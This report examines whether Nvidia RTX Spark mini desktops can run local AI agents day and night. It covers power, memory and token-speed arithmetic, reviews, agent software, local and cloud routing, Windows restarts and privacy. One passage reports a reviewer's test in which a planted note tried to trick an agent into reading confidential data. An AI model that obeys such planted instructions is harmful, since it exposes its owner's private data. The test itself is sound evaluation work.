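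TDP is a limit for the chip, and a machine often uses less. The closest measurements come from Tom's Hardware's review of the DGX Spark, which has the related GB10 chip. It compares that machine with a computer built on AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, which used about 112 W while running a language model. With the longest texts tested, the AMD machine took twice as long as the DGX Spark to produce the same output and used twice as much energy per token. The two machines must therefore have drawn about the same power, near 112 W.

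An RTX Spark desktop probably draws a similar amount of power while an agent is writing, because its chip is so similar. It should draw far less while the agent waits. The average power draw of an always-on machine therefore depends much more on how many hours a day the agent works than on the 140 W limit.

Noise matters more for a machine that runs at night, especially in a bedroom or a small flat. Small fans have to spin faster than large ones to move the same amount of air, and 140 W is a lot of heat for a box of just over a liter. Timm said MSI's cooling is meant to keep the machine quiet. ASUS offers seven fan levels, so owners can reduce the noise if they accept a warmer and perhaps slower machine. Tom's Hardware found that the DGX Spark stayed quiet even during a long image-generation session. That is encouraging for the RTX Spark desktops, but the DGX Spark has a different case and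 different fans.

### How long anyone has tested one

In the longest test that a reviewer has described, Jason England used the computer for a week. His Tom's Guide article, *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC*, has a section on running a local agent, but there doesn't seem to be a published test in which one of these desktops ran an agent without a break for days or weeks.

Timing partly explains this. England, Timm, Chiappetta, and Hunt and Bowden all published on 18 November, the day the desktops went on sale, so they had to finish testing before then. Schilling (2026) also tested the GR1X in November, in *RTX Spark im Mini-PC* for the German site Hardwareluxx. By early December, even the first customers had owned their machines for less than three weeks.

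Benchmarks that take minutes or hours can show whether a new, clean cooling system can handle 140 W, but not how well it works after months of dust and fan wear, or how often the machine crashes while unattended. A useful test would keep an agent working for several weeks on both a desktop and an RTX Spark laptop in an ordinary warm room, and record clock speed, temperature and every interruption.

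## Which AI models can they run, and how well do those models do agent work?

An agent can use a local model only if the model fits in memory along with Windows, the agent program and the text the agent is working on. The best-known model of the size Nvidia advertises is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its parameters and run it. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) lists it at 117 billion parameters and 65 GB.

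At exactly 4 bits each, 117 billion parameters would take up 58.5 GB. The file is larger partly because OpenAI used MXFP4, a format that averages 4.25 bits per parameter because it adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers. About 115 billion parameters in this format take up 61 GB. OpenAI left the other 2 billion at 16 bits, which adds 4 GB.

Tom's Hardware gives about 60 GB for the same model, probably because it uses binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger and are the unit computer makers use for memory. In those units, loading the model would leave about 3 GB free on a 64 GB machine, which is less than Windows needs, and 67 GB free on a 128 GB machine.

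In practice, the limit on a 64 GB machine is a little lower still. StorageReview, a site that tests business hardware, compared the 64 GB and 128 GB versions of a Dell desktop with the related GB10 chip. They performed equally until the 64 GB version ran out of its 58.8 GB of usable memory, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). That Dell runs Linux, and an RTX Spark desktop with Windows is unlikely to leave much more memory free. Łysoń (2026), in *W pełni lokalne AI do firmy*, an experiment for the Polish site CHIP, also pointed out that an RTX Spark machine divides its memory between the processor and the graphics processor, so neither can freely use all of it.

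To run a 120-billion-parameter model on a 64 GB machine, the owner would have to compress it to about 3 bits per parameter, or 45 GB, which would further reduce its accuracy.

### The key-value cache and the million-token claim

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write the next token, the model compares another list, the query, with the keys of the earlier tokens to determine how much of each token's value to use. Keys and values don't change once computed. They are the intermediate results that the software keeps between rounds of an agent's loop, in a store called the key-value cache.

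Its size follows from the model's design:

cache size = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and heads are parallel copies of the comparison within a layer. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers use only the last 128 tokens, so their part of the cache stays small. The other 18 layers have 8 key-value heads with 64 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 36,864 bytes. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, has 80 layers that all use the whole text, and its heads are twice as large. Each token adds 327,680 bytes, almost nine times as much, although Llama has far fewer parameters.

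| Length of text | Cache for gpt-oss-120b | Cache for Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.3 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 44,000 tokens (the forty invoices) | 1.6 GB | 14 GB |
| 131,072 tokens | 4.8 GB | 43 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 37 GB | 328 GB |

Nvidia claimed in June that RTX Spark could combine 120 billion parameters with a million tokens of context, but it didn't name a model that could do so. The most obvious candidate, gpt-oss-120b, can't, because OpenAI built it for texts of up to 131,072 tokens, about an eighth of the advertised length. The largest RTX Spark machine has enough memory for that model and a million-token cache, which would together need about 102 GB. But with a cache like Llama's, a million tokens would need more than twice that machine's memory for the cache alone.

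The claim is more plausible for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters that Nvidia designed for texts of up to a million tokens. Most of its layers summarize the earlier text in a fixed-size store, and only a few use ordinary attention, so its cache grows slowly as the text gets longer. Nvidia's claim therefore seems achievable on a 128 GB machine with a few suitable models, but a buyer can't assume it holds for every model with 120 billion parameters.

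### The speed limit on writing

Because the chip reads the parameters again for every token, memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on writing speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the chip has to read 60 GB per token to run one with 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each. At 300 GB/s, it can write at most 5 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

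Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this reading. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks 4 of 128. The model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, or about 2.6 GB at 4 bits, which raises the ceiling to nearly 120 tokens a second. All the experts still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. Such models therefore suit RTX Spark desktops, which have a lot of fairly slow memory.

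The table compares this ceiling with measured speeds for one request at a time. The ceiling assumes 4 bits per parameter and a bandwidth of 300 GB/s for the GR1X and 273 GB/s for the DGX Spark. The GR1X result is from StorageReview, as reported by Voltgrid News. The Gemma result and the lower figure for each gpt-oss model are from *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* by Ollama, which develops a popular program for running local models. The other results are from Nvidia.

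| Model | Parameters used per token | Machine | Ceiling, tokens a second | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | ASUS GR1X | 22 | 13.1 | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 billion | DGX Spark | 39 | 22.7 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | DGX Spark | 46 | 24.3 | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | DGX Spark | 152 | 58.3 and 82.7 | 38% and 55% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | DGX Spark | 107 | 41.1 and 55.4 | 38% and 52% |

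Most of the results fall between 50 and 60 percent of the ceiling, despite the different models and testers. Buyers can therefore roughly estimate a model's speed by dividing the bandwidth by the gigabytes read per token and halving the result. By that rule, a dense model with 120 billion parameters would generate two or three tokens a second on an RTX Spark desktop. The measurements come from the older DGX Spark. The RTX Spark desktop has about 10 percent more bandwidth, which suggests it would run gpt-oss-120b at 45 to 60 tokens a second.

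Part of the shortfall comes from assuming 4 bits per parameter. The Qwen3.8 file averages nearly 5, so its true ceiling on the GR1X is about 18 tokens a second. The correction is larger for gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI left 1.5 billion of the 5.1 billion parameters it uses per token at 16 bits. Unless the software shrinks those parameters, the chip reads about 5 GB per token and can't exceed 60 tokens a second at 300 GB/s. Another part of the shortfall arises because no chip achieves its full theoretical bandwidth.

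Nvidia's and Ollama's results for the same models differ because the companies used different software and test conditions. Nvidia had each model read 2,048 tokens and write 128, using llama.cpp for the gpt-oss models. Ollama used its own program and ran each test ten times, asking for a summary of part of *A Tale of Two Cities* and limiting the answer to 500 tokens. A 35 percent difference between two programs on the same machine is larger than the gain Nvidia expects from the desktops' higher power limit.

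Writing also slows as the text grows, because the chip must read the growing key-value cache for every new token. With gpt-oss-120b at its maximum length, the cache adds 4.8 GB to the 5 GB of parameters read for each token, which cuts the speed ceiling to about 30 tokens a second. In one test in *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080*, a Mac Studio running this model slowed from 34 tokens a second to 6 as the text got longer, though software may have caused part of the slowdown.

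### Getting more than one token from each reading

The ceiling applies to a single request that produces one token at a time. When several requests arrive together, the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, which is called batching. With eight simultaneous requests, StorageReview measured a total of 40.0 tokens a second on the GR1X, about three times its speed with one request, and 39.8 on the MSI EdgeMesa. Each of the eight requests ran at only about 5 tokens a second.

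An always-on agent could benefit from running requests in parallel even with a single owner. The forty invoices don't depend on one another until the agent looks for duplicates, so the program could handle eight at a time. With Qwen3.8 27B, writing the 12,000 tokens of short replies would then take about 5 minutes instead of 15. The agent program has to support parallel work, and each request needs its own cache.

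LMSYS (2025), a research group that develops software for running language models, reached a similar conclusion about the DGX Spark, finding that it worked best when serving smaller models with batching. The machine could load gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 70B, but LMSYS considered them better suited to prototypes and experiments than to production. That seems fair for a dense model such as Llama, which has a ceiling of about 8 tokens a second, but less fair to gpt-oss-120b, which generates text quickly enough for one person's agent. LMSYS also warned that software for the DGX Spark was at an early stage and that the test results might go out of date.

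A small draft model can also speed up single requests. It proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass through its parameters. The software keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one the main model would not have written, so one pass can produce several tokens. Nvidia reports that this technique, together with other improvements to llama.cpp, doubled the speed of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 27B. If Qwen3.8 27B gained as much over StorageReview's result, it would write about 26 tokens a second on the GR1X, which is above the simple ceiling.

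The gain was smaller, 1.6 times, for the 35-billion-parameter versions, which are mixture-of-experts models. Different tokens in a draft often need different experts, so checking them together requires reading more expert weights from memory. Drafting also works better on predictable text such as program code than on text with many possible continuations.

### The time it takes to read

On the DGX Spark, gpt-oss-120b read 1,169 tokens a second in Ollama's test and 1,725 in Nvidia's, about 30 times as fast as it wrote. At those speeds, it would take 19 to 28 seconds to read 32,768 tokens, which Tom's Hardware equates with about 25,000 words.

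A chatbot user might wait that long once, after uploading a document, but an agent reads something new in nearly every round. The new text in the invoice job adds up to about 44,000 tokens, which gpt-oss-120b would take 25 to 38 seconds to read. Writing would take much longer, about four or five minutes with brief replies and 36 to 49 minutes with long reasoning before each action.

Those reading times are correct only if the software reuses the cache from one round to the next, which it can't always do. The keys and values for a token depend on everything before it, so a change near the beginning of the text makes the cache for everything after it useless. An agent program might make such a change by inserting the current time at the top of its instructions, or by shortening an old part of the conversation to save space. Two agents taking turns may also push each other's caches out of memory.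 In the worst case, the model would reread everything in each of the 120 rounds, and reading would take 24 to 36 minutes instead of half a minute.

Models read very long texts more slowly per token because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a model designed like gpt-oss-120b reading a million tokens, these comparisons would need about fourteen times as much arithmetic as everything else, averaged over the whole text. If the chip handled both kinds of arithmetic equally well, reading would take between two and a half and four hours, compared with 10 to 14 minutes at short-text speeds. Models with fewer ordinary attention layers would take less time, but an owner who wants to use the advertised million tokens should plan to do it overnight.

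### Models for 64 and 128 GB

StorageReview and Łysoń both tested Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the fall of 2026. It takes up about 16 GB in the 4-bit format that StorageReview used, so it fits easily on either size of desktop. The table lists other models that fit. Its speeds for the gpt-oss models are the DGX Spark results plus 10 percent, and those for Qwen 3.6 35B and Nemotron 3 Super come from the rule of thumb.

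| Model | Type | Size at about 4 bits | Smallest desktop | Likely writing speed, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture-of-experts | 14 GB | 64 GB | 65–90 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Dense | 16 GB | 64 GB | 13 (measured) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Mixture-of-experts | About 20 GB | 64 GB | About 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mixture-of-experts | 65 GB | 128 GB | 45–60 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mixture-of-experts | 60 GB or more | 128 GB | About 25 |

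The gpt-oss-120b model generates text at least three times as fast as a model less than a quarter of its size because it uses only about a fifth as many parameters for each token. Speed is therefore a poor guide to a model's abilities, and a newer dense model may perform better than an older, larger mixture-of-experts model. The two gpt-oss models were already more than a year old when the desktops went on sale.

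Extra memory can also hold a more accurate copy of a small model. At 8 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes up 27 GB, which still fits in a 64 GB machine. But the chip must read nearly twice as much data for each token, so the maximum speed falls to 11 tokens a second. At 16 bits, it would be less than 6. Owners with memory to spare may do better to keep two models loaded, a fast one for routine steps and a slower one for difficult decisions.

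The more expensive 128 GB desktop offers little extra benefit to someone who expects to use Qwen3.8 27B. Memory speed appears to be the same in both sizes, and the Dell machines StorageReview tested performed equally as long as the work fit in memory. The 128 GB version makes sense mainly for models such as gpt-oss-120b, for very long texts, or for running several models at once.

A model that doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory can sometimes still run. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* reports about 12 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b on an ordinary PC that kept most of the model outside its graphics card, compared with 41 on the DGX Spark. Tom's Hardware concluded that at the frontier of local AI, fitting a model into memory matters more than speed. That priority makes sense for an agent that works overnight, provided that the larger model does better work.

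### What reviewers found about the work itself

The most ambitious attempt to measure that work is CHIP's *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje*, in which Łysoń (2026) tested a GR1X with 64 GB of memory. He had concluded from earlier tests that charting the speed of a few models doesn't show what such a computer is good for. New models appear almost monthly, software updates change the results, and the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

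Łysoń therefore built his own benchmark to find out how much correct work of different kinds the machine could do in a given time. It measured how fast the model wrote and whether it completed tasks correctly, ran the code it produced to see if it worked, and tested how it handled documents and behaved as an agent. It also tested how extra reasoning changed the time taken and the quality of the answers.

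He illustrated the problem with two imaginary computers, one producing 40 tokens a second and the other 15. The slower one may be more useful if it can run a larger model that solves problems the smaller model can't. Suppose each attempt at a task takes 2,000 tokens. The fast computer makes 72 attempts an hour and the slow one 27. If the small model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the large one 90 percent, the small model completes about 22 tasks an hour and the large one about 24. But the small model also produces about 50 wrong results an hour, compared with fewer than three for the large one, and the owner of an agent left running overnight has to find them in the morning.

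Łysoń's headline describes the GR1X as a computer of the future that almost nobody needs today. He wrote that it was not a revolution but one example of an increasingly interesting category, and that Nvidia had entered that category rather late. He thought it a more natural choice than Apple or AMD machines for people who develop AI software with Nvidia's tools. Those developers are a narrower group than the households in Nvidia's examples.

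His October experiment was closer to the kind of office work the makers describe for an agent. He gave Qwen3.8 27B six invoices and 29 company documents on an ASUS laptop with 128 GB of memory and the same chip. In this kind of work, an invoice may look correct until someone compares it with the order, a signed amendment and a revised purchasing procedure. The model had to choose which documents to list, search and open, then reach a decision and save a report. Łysoń also planted a note to trick it into reading confidential data, and at the end he disconnected the internet to see whether it could keep working.

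Nvidia's software ran the model, but Łysoń had to supply the rest of the setup himself, using Python scripts and an older project from his student days. The scripts carried out the model's requests and could block any he had not allowed. He stressed that his agent was a model with a limited set of tools, not an all-knowing chatbot with access to the whole computer. How well an agent works depends on these tools as well as on the model, so a speed test of Qwen3.8 27B is weak evidence of how well it would handle another user's invoices.

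In his TechRadar review of 4 December, Bithrey was more enthusiastic than Łysoń. He was impressed by the GR1X's local AI performance and also praised its creative performance, but complained about the price and ports. Tom's Guide was between the two, calling an RTX Spark mini PC "brilliant" but the extra cost of its AI abilities optional for most people. The reviewers disagreed mostly about who needs such a machine, and none dismissed it as incapable of running useful models.

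### The gap to cloud models

Small differences in reliability matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because errors accumulate. Suppose a model chooses the right action 99 percent of the time and never corrects its mistakes. It would complete all 120 rounds of the invoice job without an error only about 30 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent reliability, that figure rises to 89 percent. Real agents can recover from some errors, such as when a tool returns a "file not found" error, but a wrong amount in a spreadsheet produces no warning.

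There doesn't seem to be a published test that runs the same agent tasks on one of these desktops and on the best cloud models of late 2026, then counts the correct results. Without one, nobody can put a reliable percentage on the gap.

The difference between local and cloud models is probably substantial. Walker and ASUS both reserved the hardest tasks for cloud models, even though the two companies profit from selling the desktops and have reason to play down the difference.

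General comparisons of open-weight and cloud models can mislead buyers, because the strongest open-weight models are often far too large for these machines. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and would take up about 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, nearly four times the memory of the largest RTX Spark desktop. An open model reported to be catching up with the best cloud models may therefore be one that no owner of a GR1X or an EdgeMesa can load. Even when a model does fit, its published scores may come from a 16-bit version, while the desktop runs a somewhat less accurate 4-bit copy.

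## What software keeps an agent running day and night?

Suppose a small office keeps a shared folder for letters from customers. The owner wants an agent to check it every hour, draft a reply to each new letter and send the draft to her phone. On an RTX Spark desktop, this job depends on several layers of software.

| Layer | Its part in the job | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Keeps the model in memory and answers requests from other programs | llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio |
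| Agent program | Runs the loop of requests, tool calls and results | Hermes Agent, ASUS Zenni Claw |
| Tools | Open the letters, extract their text and save the drafts | File access, document conversion, web browser |
| Scheduler | Starts the job each hour | Built into Hermes |
| Messaging | Carries drafts to the phone and instructions back | Telegram, WhatsApp, email |

The agent program sends text to a model server on the same machine, and the server returns the model's reply. Most model servers accept requests in the format OpenAI uses for its cloud service. Nous Research says Hermes works with any server that accepts this format, so an owner can replace a local model with a cloud model without changing the agent. The shared format also lets other programs, including two of Nvidia's tools, intercept and redirect requests from the agent to the model.

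### Hermes Agent

ASUS describes Hermes as an agent that operates desktop programs, the terminal and local files. Nous Research's documentation index, *Hermes Agent*, also lists tools for controlling a web browser, sending email through Gmail, editing Google documents and converting PDFs and Office files into text. The letter job needs only file access and document conversion.

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so Hermes stores information in two memory files, MEMORY.md and USER.md, and can search past conversations. It can also write "skills", which are saved instructions for a kind of task. If the owner corrects the layout of a letter, Hermes could save the corrected layout as a skill and use it for later letters.

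Scheduled jobs make less use of this memory than an owner might expect. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* explains that each job starts in a new session without any context from the current chat, so its instructions have to be complete. "Reply in the usual tone" will work only if the instructions, or a skill attached to the job, describe that tone.

Hermes also uses the model for tasks the owner didn't request. Crosley, who maintains a guide to the program, reports that version 0.23.4 by default uses the main model for side tasks such as compressing long conversations and naming sessions. These tasks add to the bill if the model runs in the cloud, and if it runs on a desktop, they slow the owner's jobs by competing for the same chip.

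ASUS calls its arrangement with Nous Research a strategic partnership to bring Hermes to its RTX Spark computers. Its November announcement, which TechPowerUp reprinted, lists two concrete results. An official skill connects Hermes to MuseTree, ASUS's program for generating images and video, and ASUS supplies tested workflows that Hermes can run in ComfyUI, an open-source program for the same purpose. These help people make images and video but don't help keep the agent running. Owners of the MSI and Dell desktops can also install Hermes.

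### How the hourly check works

The scheduler runs inside the Hermes gateway, a background program that also handles messages. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the gateway checks for due jobs every 60 seconds. It starts a new agent session for each one, runs the instructions and sends the final answer to a chosen destination, such as a Telegram chat. The owner can create a job by asking for it in ordinary language.

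Most hours will bring no new letters. The owner can attach a short script that runs before the model and lists the files that have arrived since the last check, so the model doesn't have to work that out. Hermes can also run a script on a schedule without using the model, which would be enough to send a message saying that three letters have arrived.

The owner reads the draft in Telegram and can reply there, for example to ask for a shorter version. Telegram carries the messages both ways, so she can do this from a train without connecting her phone directly to the desktop. Hermes also has a desktop app and a web dashboard for inspecting its jobs and settings.

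Hermes sends an alert when a job fails. If the same error recurs, it waits six hours before sending a reminder, and after three failures in a row it suggests that the owner fix, pause or remove the job. If a recurring job can't reach its model because of a brief network fault, Hermes tries again after 5, 15 and 30 minutes.

But a gateway that has stopped can't send an alert. If the desktop loses power, the owner stops receiving drafts, as she would in a week without letters. A daily message, sent even when there is nothing to report, would let her distinguish a failure from a week without letters.

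### Zenni Claw

ASUS (2026) also released a beta of its own agent program, Zenni Claw, on 24 July for supported ASUS devices. It is meant for people who don't want to configure an agent themselves. According to the ASUS user guide, an installer sets up the Linux environment, the local model and a filter for passwords and malicious instructions. The program comes with prepared tasks, such as a morning briefing and a flight monitor, and works through Telegram or WhatsApp. Owners can choose a default local model and a default cloud model, and Zenni Claw divides tasks between them.

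ASUS includes Zenni Claw with the GR1X, but RTX Spark isn't on the guide's list of hardware for local models, which has an RTX 5090 and some Intel and AMD chips. The list probably predates the desktop. According to the guide, connections to MuseTree, ASUS's image program, are still in development, so Hermes seems to have been connected to it before ASUS's own agent was.

### How Switchyard chooses between local and cloud models

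Switchyard, Nvidia's open-source software, works with Hermes and other agents. The agent sends each request to Switchyard as if it were a single model, and Switchyard passes the request to one of the actual models. These can include a local model, but Switchyard doesn't start or manage the local model's server, according to Nvidia's *Overview*.

Switchyard can choose a model in several ways. A classifier uses another language model to assess whether the cheaper model is good enough for the request. An escalation router starts each conversation on the cheaper model and moves it to the stronger one if a judge model detects lasting trouble. A stage router normally needs no extra model, because it uses the results of the agent's recent tool calls.

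According to Nvidia's *Stage-Router Routing*, the score moves toward the stronger model after errors, activity that neither reads nor writes, or long periods of reading without output. Recent writing and editing move it toward the cheaper model. Switchyard uses the tanh function to convert the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. One full signal gives a confidence of about 0.46, just below the recommended threshold of 0.5, so changing the model usually takes a second signal, though a critical error is enough by itself.

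If the confidence is below the threshold, the request goes to a default model the owner has chosen. The first request in a session always goes to the default because there are no tool results to judge. The letter job's hourly check starts a new session each time, so if the default is the stronger cloud model, at least 24 requests a day will go to the cloud, even if nobody has written.

Nvidia designed the stage router for coding agents and used programming tasks to set the recommended threshold. An agent that answers letters may read several documents before it writes anything, which resembles the exploration stage of a coding task. The router could therefore use the cloud more than the difficulty of the letters justifies.

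The published results vary widely. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tested the escalation router on 145 tasks, including customer support and investigating faults. The router sent requests to either Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the cheaper model, or Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger one. Nvidia reports that only 7 percent of requests went to Opus and that costs fell by 74 percent compared with using a frontier model for everything. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points.

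In Classmethod's *Automatically routing Slack agent requests with NeMo Switchyard*, a team used the same cheaper model with the classifier and as the judge. Over a few days, 279 of 302 requests, or 92 percent, went to the stronger model, and the team concluded that an untrained model could not do the judging. The two tests used different tasks and routers, so they don't show which method is better. But installing Switchyard doesn't guarantee that most work will stay on the desktop, so an owner should check Switchyard's request counts after a few days.

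### How PAIR lets a laptop use the desktop's model

PAIR, short for Personal AI Router, distributes requests among the computers on a home or office network. Nvidia presented it at IFA in September 2026. It differs from Switchyard, which selects the model that answers a request rather than the computer that runs the model.

The owner installs PAIR on each computer and approves the connections between them. An agent on the laptop sends its request to the laptop's copy of PAIR. Nvidia says PAIR looks for a computer that is awake, has a working model server and holds the exact model the agent asked for. It also factors in how busy each computer is. It sends the whole request to one machine over an encrypted connection and returns the answer to the agent. The agent itself needs no changes.

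The laptop needs no model server or powerful graphics processor of its own, according to Nvidia's *Route independent local AI requests across paired systems*. It does need PAIR, because PAIR rejects requests that come directly from other computers. PAIR 1.0.0 supports RTX Spark on Windows and can install a version of llama.cpp that uses RTX Spark's graphics processor.

PAIR can't combine the memory of two computers, so two 64 GB desktops can't run a model that needs 100 GB. Extra machines help only when an agent makes several independent requests at once.

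Nvidia demonstrated this with Hermes and five subagents, helper agents that each take part of a task. They sorted an invented household inbox using Qwen 3.6 35B. One RTX Spark laptop took 18 minutes on average, while the same laptop together with a DGX Spark and an RTX 5090 took 8 minutes and 48 seconds. The three computers were about twice as fast as the laptop alone, although the RTX 5090 by itself is much more powerful than the laptop. An agent that answers one letter at a time would gain almost nothing from the extra computers. Nvidia called the demonstration unofficial and said it didn't promise similar gains elsewhere.

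PAIR also doesn't keep a laptop's agent running after the owner closes the laptop, because the desktop runs only the model. Nvidia describes PAIR as a system for computers on the same local network, so it doesn't suit a laptop in a hotel. In the arrangement Walker described, agents keep working while the laptop travels. That requires running the agent program itself on the desktop, and the owner can then reach it through a messaging app.

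### What can stop the agent in Windows

The desktops run ordinary Windows 11, so an agent has to cope with the same interruptions as any other program.

| Interruption | What the software does | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Hermes retries recurring jobs that fail because the network isn't ready after waking | Turn off automatic sleep |
| Restart for an update | The Hermes gateway starts at the next login | Choose when Windows may restart, and make sure someone or something logs in |
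| Crash or power cut | Hermes records the interrupted run but doesn't repeat it | Get the PC running and logged in again, then check the job |
| Program without an Arm version | Windows translates most of them | Check important programs and drivers before buying |

Sleep is the easiest of these to prevent. Windows has separate settings for turning off the screen and putting the computer to sleep, so the screen can switch off while the agent keeps working.

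Restarts for updates are harder to avoid. Windows regularly installs security updates that need a restart, and it tries not to restart during the owner's "active hours". This tends to push restarts to the night, when most PCs are not in use but an always-on agent may be in the middle of its longest job.

On Windows, Hermes doesn't normally restart with the computer until somebody logs in. Nous Research's *Windows (Native) Guide* says this is deliberate, on the assumption that the typical user wants the gateway to start at login and stop at logout. That suits a personal laptop but not a desktop that runs unattended. The guide says the owner can instead set up the gateway as a Windows service, which starts with the computer, but this takes administrator rights and manual work. On Linux, Hermes has a built-in command that installs the gateway to start with the machine.

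Windows can also sign the user back in automatically after an update and then lock the screen, which should start the gateway. This doesn't help after a power cut. Permanent automatic login would help, but it would also let anyone who can switch on the computer use the owner's account. The ASUS guide says Zenni Claw can start "upon boot" but doesn't say whether that means before anyone logs in.

The owner also has to make sure the model server restarts automatically, or the agent will have no model to use.

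### Missed and interrupted jobs

Hermes handles a missed job according to how the owner scheduled it. If the job has a fixed clock time, Nous Research lets Hermes start it late by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of two hours. If a daily report is due at 2:00 but the power fails at 1:00 and the gateway doesn't return until 7:00, Hermes skips the report until the next day. The owner can extend the limit to 24 hours for each job.

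The letter job is less vulnerable. If the desktop is off for five hours, the agent can find all the letters that arrived in the meantime when it next checks, provided its instructions cover every unanswered letter and not just those from the last hour.

An interruption mid-run is more troublesome. Hermes can't determine whether the agent had already finished some of its actions, so it leaves the run for the owner to review. This is sensible for an agent that sends email or places orders, because a restart could repeat those actions. A repeat would do little harm if the agent only writes drafts, but the owner still has to notice the interruption and restart the work.

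### Linux tools and programs without Arm versions

Hermes doesn't need Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. Nous Research's *Windows (WSL2) Guide* recommends WSL mainly to people who already do Linux development, and says that chat, scheduling and most other features work directly in Windows. For the letter job, running Hermes directly in Windows is simpler because the shared folder is already there. The two versions keep their data in different places, so an owner who switches can't expect the agent's memory to carry over automatically.

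Zenni Claw relies on WSL. So does NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for running agents in a restricted environment, when it runs on a Windows PC. Their installers do much of the setup, but the Linux environment must also start correctly after each restart.

The main programs for a local agent already have Arm versions, but there are gaps in some smaller parts. According to Nous Research, the web browser that Hermes installs is still built for Intel and AMD chips, so Windows has to translate it. The browser should still work, but translation may slow an agent that spends most of its time on websites. Faster-Whisper, a program that turns speech into text on the user's own machine, isn't available in Hermes on Windows for Arm. An owner who wants to send voice messages has to set up another program or use a cloud service.

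An agent that operates desktop programs also depends on how well those programs run. Adobe's Illustrator and InDesign now have Arm versions, and Walker reports that Illustrator's runs up to 30 percent faster than when Windows translates the program. Substance 3D Painter's Arm version is a public beta. Drivers are a greater risk because Windows can't translate them. If the office scans its letters with an old scanner that has no Arm driver, the letters won't reach the folder unless another computer scans them.

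Nvidia and its partners have dealt with much of the product-specific software, including the Arm versions and the connection between agents and local models. They have done less about ordinary Windows maintenance. ASUS's launch announcement bases its round-the-clock claim on cooling and doesn't mention sleep, updates or power cuts. An owner can test the setup by restarting the desktop and checking whether the next scheduled message arrives without anyone touching the keyboard.

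## How safe and how private is an unattended agent on such a machine?

ASUS's promise that data "stays on the desk" describes where a model processes a document. It doesn't limit what the agent can do with the document afterwards. An agent with a local model can still email a confidential letter to the wrong person, so a private machine can be unsafe. An agent with a cloud model sends data off the machine, but its owner can make it safer by confining it to a single folder.

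### Where one letter goes

Suppose a customer of the small office described earlier writes to dispute a bill, giving her name, address and account number. In a fully local run, the agent program opens the file, extracts the text and passes it to the model server on the same PC. The model writes a reply, and the program saves it in a drafts folder. Nothing leaves the machine, and the job would work with the internet disconnected, so Walker's claim about "locally processed" files is fully true here.

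Copies of the letter's text may remain on the machine, though, in the history of past sessions, which Hermes can search, and in log or memory files. Deleting the original removes none of these copies. A burglar could also steal them easily, because the computer is small enough to carry under one arm. Drive encryption helps, but much less if the owner has set up automatic login, because the PC then unlocks itself when the thief plugs it in.

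Most useful jobs need some outside service, and each one changes what leaves the PC.

| The agent also uses | What leaves the PC | Who can read it | What still stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Nothing | Nobody outside | Everything |
| A cloud model | The letter's text, the instructions and earlier results from the same session | The model's provider | The original file and any files the agent didn't open |
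| Web search | The search terms, which may include the customer's name | The search company and the sites visited | The rest of the letter, unless the agent copies it into a search |
| Email or Telegram | The draft and any attachments | The service and the recipient | The model's working and unsent files |

The office's job belongs in the last row even with a local model, because it sends each draft to the owner's phone through Telegram. Telegram's chats with bots aren't end-to-end encrypted, so its servers handle each draft in readable form. A draft reply to a billing dispute normally includes the customer's name and the disputed amount.

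Each request to a cloud model includes the session's text so far, so a letter opened in the second round is usually part of every later request. Switchyard can start a conversation on a local model and move it to the cloud when the work goes badly. A letter that only the local model had read then goes to the cloud with the rest of the conversation. If the model that judges a task's difficulty also runs in the cloud, the text leaves the PC even when the local model does the work.

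The difficulty of a request is a poor guide to how sensitive its data is. A medical certificate, for example, may be easy to summarize but is still private. In June Nvidia said that OpenShell, its software for restricting agents, could route requests to local models according to the user's privacy rules and disguise personal information in requests sent to the cloud. Software of this kind typically replaces names and numbers with placeholders, but it can miss some. The remaining text can also identify people without naming them, as a letter about last Saturday's fire at the village bakery would identify the baker.

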